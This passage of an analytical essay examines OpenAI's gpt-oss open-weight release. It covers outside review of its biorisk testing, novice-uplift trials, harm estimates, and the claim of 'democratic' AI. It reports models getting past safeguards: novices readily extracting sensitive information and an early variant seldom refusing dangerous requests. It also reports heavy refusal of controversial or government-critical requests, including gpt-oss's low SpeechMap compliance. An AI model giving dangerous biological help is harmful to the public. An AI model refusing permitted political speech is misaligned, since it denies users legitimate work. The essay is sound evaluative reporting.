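OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from an altered version of o4-mini, and they questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added TroubleshootingBench, gave the model more practice at finding errors in lab procedures and replaced an outdated virology test. It is a good sign that OpenAI made these changes, because they could have produced a worse result for the company. OpenAI turned down other suggestions, including one to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one across all the evaluations. It had tried this in part and expected full reruns to add little.

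METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts 9 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. It removed one reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, and says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also left out some routes to harm, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

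METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI never published clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, though METR had asked for them. The paper refers to "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Fixing a threshold in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing the score, but outsiders can't check that the company kept to a threshold they never see. They can check that gpt-oss did worse than the experts on certain tests, but they have to take OpenAI's word that this puts the model below High.

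Outside testing has since become more open. For gpt-oss, the public got OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings. In 2026, SecureBio published its own findings on another OpenAI model, including a version without biological safeguards, in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio found that an early variant seldom refused certain dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate filters were off, and OpenAI corrected this before the release. OpenAI is also replacing the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

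### Written tests and laboratory work

A commenter with laboratory experience objected under Greenblatt's post that none of these tests can provide much evidence about real biological risk, because making a weapon requires work with living cells and viruses. Much of the skill is manual, such as knowing how to hold a pipette without contaminating the sample or how hard to press when crushing cells. This kind of skill is hard to write down and therefore hard to test in writing.

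Two studies from February 2026 largely support this. Neither tested gpt-oss, but novices in both had access to o3 and o4-mini, the models closest to it in OpenAI's comparisons. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems, including the four benchmarks that SecureBio had used on gpt-oss. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

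In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further in most of the individual steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

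This trial is the best evidence that models of about this strength were not High in mid-2025, but it is not strong. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They supplied the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and their volunteers had only four hours of training in using the models. They warned against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and cited the gpt-oss paper for that idea.

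### Estimates of benefit and harm

Greenblatt estimated the harm, which Altman had left out of his forecast of "far more good than bad". He thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35% chance for o3, which OpenAI had used for comparison. He guessed that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. This is an average over possible futures, most of which presumably include no attack. A 1 in 500 chance of an attack that kills a million people would give the same figure.

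Greenblatt nevertheless thought the release would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, and tentatively supported it. One benefit he expected was better safety research, including at Redwood, because researchers can study an open model directly. The deaths made him reluctant to endorse the release strongly, so his view was less favorable than Altman's "far more good than bad". Another commenter thought the risk was close to zero because the model did well on benchmarks but made too many things up to be of much use. Greenblatt found this plausible, and the model's poor factual recall supports it, especially for novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong.

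People who disliked the release still tended to praise the testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited OpenAI with doing the fine-tuning, getting useful outside advice and publishing which suggestions it had rejected. He added that the company had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, failed to keep the promise and then quietly dropped it. David Manheim, who opposes publishing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". He thought the model probably added little risk because other unmonitored models could already enable bioterrorism. Mowshowitz was also fairly satisfied with the safety work, but he called the release a huge mistake, mainly because Chinese competitors could learn from the model.

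## The claim about democratic values, and the public record since the release

An open-weight model could be "based on democratic values" in several senses: its developers could work in a democracy, the public could have a say in its rules, it could answer political questions freely, or its licence could let everybody use it. Altman doesn't say in his post which he means. OpenAI came closer to specifying a meaning in a policy statement it published the same day, which is mostly about the country of origin.

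### What OpenAI meant by democratic AI

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) tied the release to OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for helping American allies and partners build AI infrastructure. OpenAI said that offering them the models would support "the global buildout of AI on US-led rails". It said the models would also give "swing states", presumably countries that had not settled on American or Chinese technology, an incentive "to build on democratic AI and not autocratic AI". OpenAI argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and called AI models a form of soft power.

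On this reading, "democratic" means roughly "American", and the claim is true but gives little information about the models. OpenAI also wrote that it had designed them to align with US policy priorities, which commits it to one country's programme rather than to democracy in general.

The statement names values including transparency, intellectual freedom and broad access. Broad access is the easiest to confirm. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models, and Willison welcomed it as a proper open-source licence. But it gives a Chinese ministry the same rights as a South Korean one, so broad access can't distinguish democratic AI from autocratic AI.

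The introduction to OpenAI's model card describes the licence, the models' abilities and the safety risks, but does not mention soft power. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, like o3, with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. OpenAI wrote those policies, and the public had no vote on them. Users can retrain gpt-oss to follow different ones, a freedom that ChatGPT customers don't have. But this gives control to individuals with the right skills and hardware rather than to the public collectively, so "liberal" would have been a better word for it than "democratic".

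### Chinese models and American policy

"Autocratic AI" referred to Chinese AI. After DeepSeek's R1 shook the industry in January 2025, many Chinese companies published open models. Gordon lists Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax among them in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*. The companies had commercial reasons for doing so. Alibaba's executives, for example, argued that free Qwen models brought customers to the company's cloud service.

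Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on technology policy at Georgetown University, gave Gordon's publication a more general explanation. She said that a leading company would rather sell access to its valuable technology, while a company that can't compete at the frontier can show how advanced it is by giving its models away. She added that free technology earns a lot of soft power. By this reasoning, OpenAI's release was a sign that American companies were behind in open models, as Gordon concluded.

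The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported open models, and OpenAI's statement praised the plan for doing so. OpenAI had lobbied for something similar in March, when it told the White House science office that the choice between open and closed models was a false one and that the country needed both. A week after the gpt-oss release, Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, said in South Korea that the United States was committed to supporting open-source and open-weight models. As Gordon reported it, his statement was about open models in general and did not endorse gpt-oss.

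### How the models answer political questions

Researchers can test the claim only where it concerns models' political answers. The Action Plan ordered tests of Chinese models, and in response NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the September 2025 comparison that found DeepSeek's models easier to jailbreak than gpt-oss and other American models. CAISI also counted how often the models' answers repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

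The underlying percentages are less dramatic. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the difference can't come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. But the American figure, like the one for jailbreaks, covers all the American models in the group, not gpt-oss alone. The test also covers only Chinese narratives, so a model that favored another government's narratives would do well on it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI".

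Later work found stronger effects in Chinese models. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The American model in that comparison was GPT-5. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests for political material even when these had little potential for collective action, and a far larger share of those with more potential. The models seem able to tell the two kinds of request apart. When the researchers asked models to classify the requests, the three that completed the task recognised harmless criticism as harmless 95.2% of the time.

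gpt-oss has its own trouble with political speech. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* gives its result on SpeechMap, a test of whether models carry out sensitive or controversial requests. gpt-oss-120b complied with under 40% of them, near the bottom of comparable open models. Some of the requests are for biased or disallowed content, so a low score may reflect general caution and not a political line. Still, it is hard to square with the "intellectual freedom" in OpenAI's statement.

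American origin is also a weak guarantee of democratic values. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84% of the time. The researchers also found Chinese state media in a large public training dataset, and signs that GPT-4o had learned from such material. Outsiders cannot check gpt-oss's training data in the same way because OpenAI has not published it.

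Osmonbekov also covers a report by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board tested ten commercial models, including at least one from DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries with restrictive speech laws, even though the testers were in Australia, compared with 14% for freer countries. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

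In an experiment directly relevant to Altman's phrase, the *Nature* researchers also took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight American model, and trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The altered model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, while the original model called it an autocracy. There is no obvious reason why this would not work on gpt-oss, and OpenAI can't prevent others from changing the values it trained into the weights.

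The evidence is mixed on whether developers can remove Chinese values as easily. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, which trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The new model did not inherit the censorship. It stated that China had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities, whereas a DeepSeek model had denied that there was evidence of camps. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance. The methods may explain the difference, since developers can train a model only on another model's answers, without starting from that model's weights.

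### How open, and for whose benefit

Of the values OpenAI listed, transparency has the weakest support, because the company kept the training data and the details of training secret. Goldman wrote that experts considered the models hardly "open". She also described the routing mechanism as secret, which is less convincing because the router is part of the file that anyone can download. Her article gives the wrong number of expert subnetworks for the model (64, where the model card has 128). A user who wants to know why gpt-oss refuses a political question can inspect and alter its weights, but can't see the data it was trained on.

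Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, defended this arrangement to Goldman. OpenAI wanted to protect its business and also be useful to the public, and he thought the best way to do both was to publish a good model without disclosing how it was made. Meta and Mistral had also withheld proprietary information. Hugging Face, the site where most people download open models, was openly pleased, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, put his name to the company's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Such supporters had a practical point, since free weights under a permissive licence are useful to a developer even if the model's maker is secretive.

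The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubted the motive. He wrote that OpenAI had stopped publishing models on the principle that doing so was dangerous, but that after Meta and then Chinese companies released excellent ones, Altman decided that "relevance might be more important than principles". This is probably right, and it fits the timing. OpenAI also declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen at launch, which is odd for a company that says it has the best open model in the world. But a competitive motive doesn't make the release less useful. Evans himself identified the customers as people who need to run their own model, find Meta's Llama too far behind and can't use a Chinese one.

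### The distillation objection

thezvi made the most damaging objection to the geopolitical case. He argued that if the aim is to keep America ahead of China, OpenAI should not give Chinese companies a model they can learn from. gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, so a laboratory can run it cheaply on many problems and train its own model on the results, a practice called distillation, which the licence allows. A laboratory could also build on the weights directly, or study them for clues to OpenAI's methods.

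He also predicted that Chinese companies would rush to distil gpt-oss and build on it, release many new models within months, and narrow the gap with American models. He expected people to then cite the new models as evidence that US export controls on chips had failed. He allowed that this might not happen if gpt-oss wasn't good enough for anyone to bother using it.

OpenAI seems to have thought about part of this. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, said before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the architecture to avoid leaking its own. That limits what competitors can learn from the design, but it doesn't stop them from copying the reasoning, which was the larger part of the worry.

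The public evidence for the forecast is thin. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking three months after the gpt-oss release and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek V3.1 had come out in the same month as gpt-oss, so it can hardly have owed much to gpt-oss. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and described that as the usual gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about six months behind, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). None of these evaluations traces a Chinese model's abilities to gpt-oss, but CAISI was not looking for that, and distillation is hard to detect from outside.

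Distillation from gpt-oss is also a poor explanation for how good Chinese models were in 2026. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss solved 42.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while GLM-5.2 solved 75.3%. A distilled model can surpass its teacher, but one that only matched gpt-oss would still be almost 33 points behind GLM-5.2. Distillation from gpt-oss may still have saved some Chinese developers time and money in 2025.

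USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, credits Chinese laboratories with advances in architecture and training that are now industry standards. It argues that wide use of open models, especially in factories and robotics, could give China data that American companies can't easily match, even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks.

### Adoption and later releases

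gpt-oss was popular at first. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads from Hugging Face after a month came to only 10% of R1's at the same age, and to less than 5% of gpt-oss's. It follows that people had downloaded gpt-oss about twice as often as R1, or more. Rented use gives a different picture. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison, which can only have been gpt-oss. A small file that runs on a laptop naturally attracts downloads, and many of those may have been people trying it once.

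Researchers also regularly use gpt-oss-120b as a tool. *Model Audit*, a 2026 test of nine American and Chinese models on 828 political prompts, uses it as one of the judges that compare the answers. A downloaded model suits this job because nobody can change or retire it during a project. In August 2026, OpenAI measured the speed of its Jalapeño chip with gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. SemiAnalysis pointed out that none of these was still among the most capable open models.

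Altman's forecast of "a meaningful uptick in the rate of innovation" is almost impossible to test with evidence like this. Developers already had R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, so only work they would not have done with those models can be attributed to gpt-oss. Such work is most likely to come from organisations that avoid Chinese models. CTGT's founder told Albergotti that financial firms and other regulated businesses were "stuck in paralysis" over whether to use models with Chinese ancestry. An American model with a permissive licence solves that problem for them if it is good enough.

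gpt-oss was bound to become less useful without a successor, and OpenAI had not promised one. Evans had warned that customers were trusting the company not to change course again. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the two models that classifies content under rules the developer supplies, but this is a specialised tool. OpenAI's main language models since then have been closed, and *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a 2026 thread on the company's forum, contains a detailed wish list for a new gpt-oss distilled from GPT-5.5.

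Events in 2026 strengthened one part of the case for open weights, but they reflect poorly on "US-led rails". *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled its two most advanced models for all users after a US export-control order of 12 June. Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their country's best models at about the same time. A decision in Washington can suddenly cut off a government that depends on a hosted American model, but not one that runs gpt-oss on its own servers.

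Other American companies have followed OpenAI into the competition over open-weight models, which it joined in 2025. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes as a new option for businesses that want faster, cheaper coding. *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) presents it as a rival to Chinese models and to closed American ones, and as part of the technology race with China.

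Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reports. Ergo beat China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private benchmarks but lost on eight of the nine public ones, in some cases by a wide margin (46.2 to 63.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work). So Chinese open models still lead on most public measures, though an American one is now close on several. Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, not including gpt-oss.
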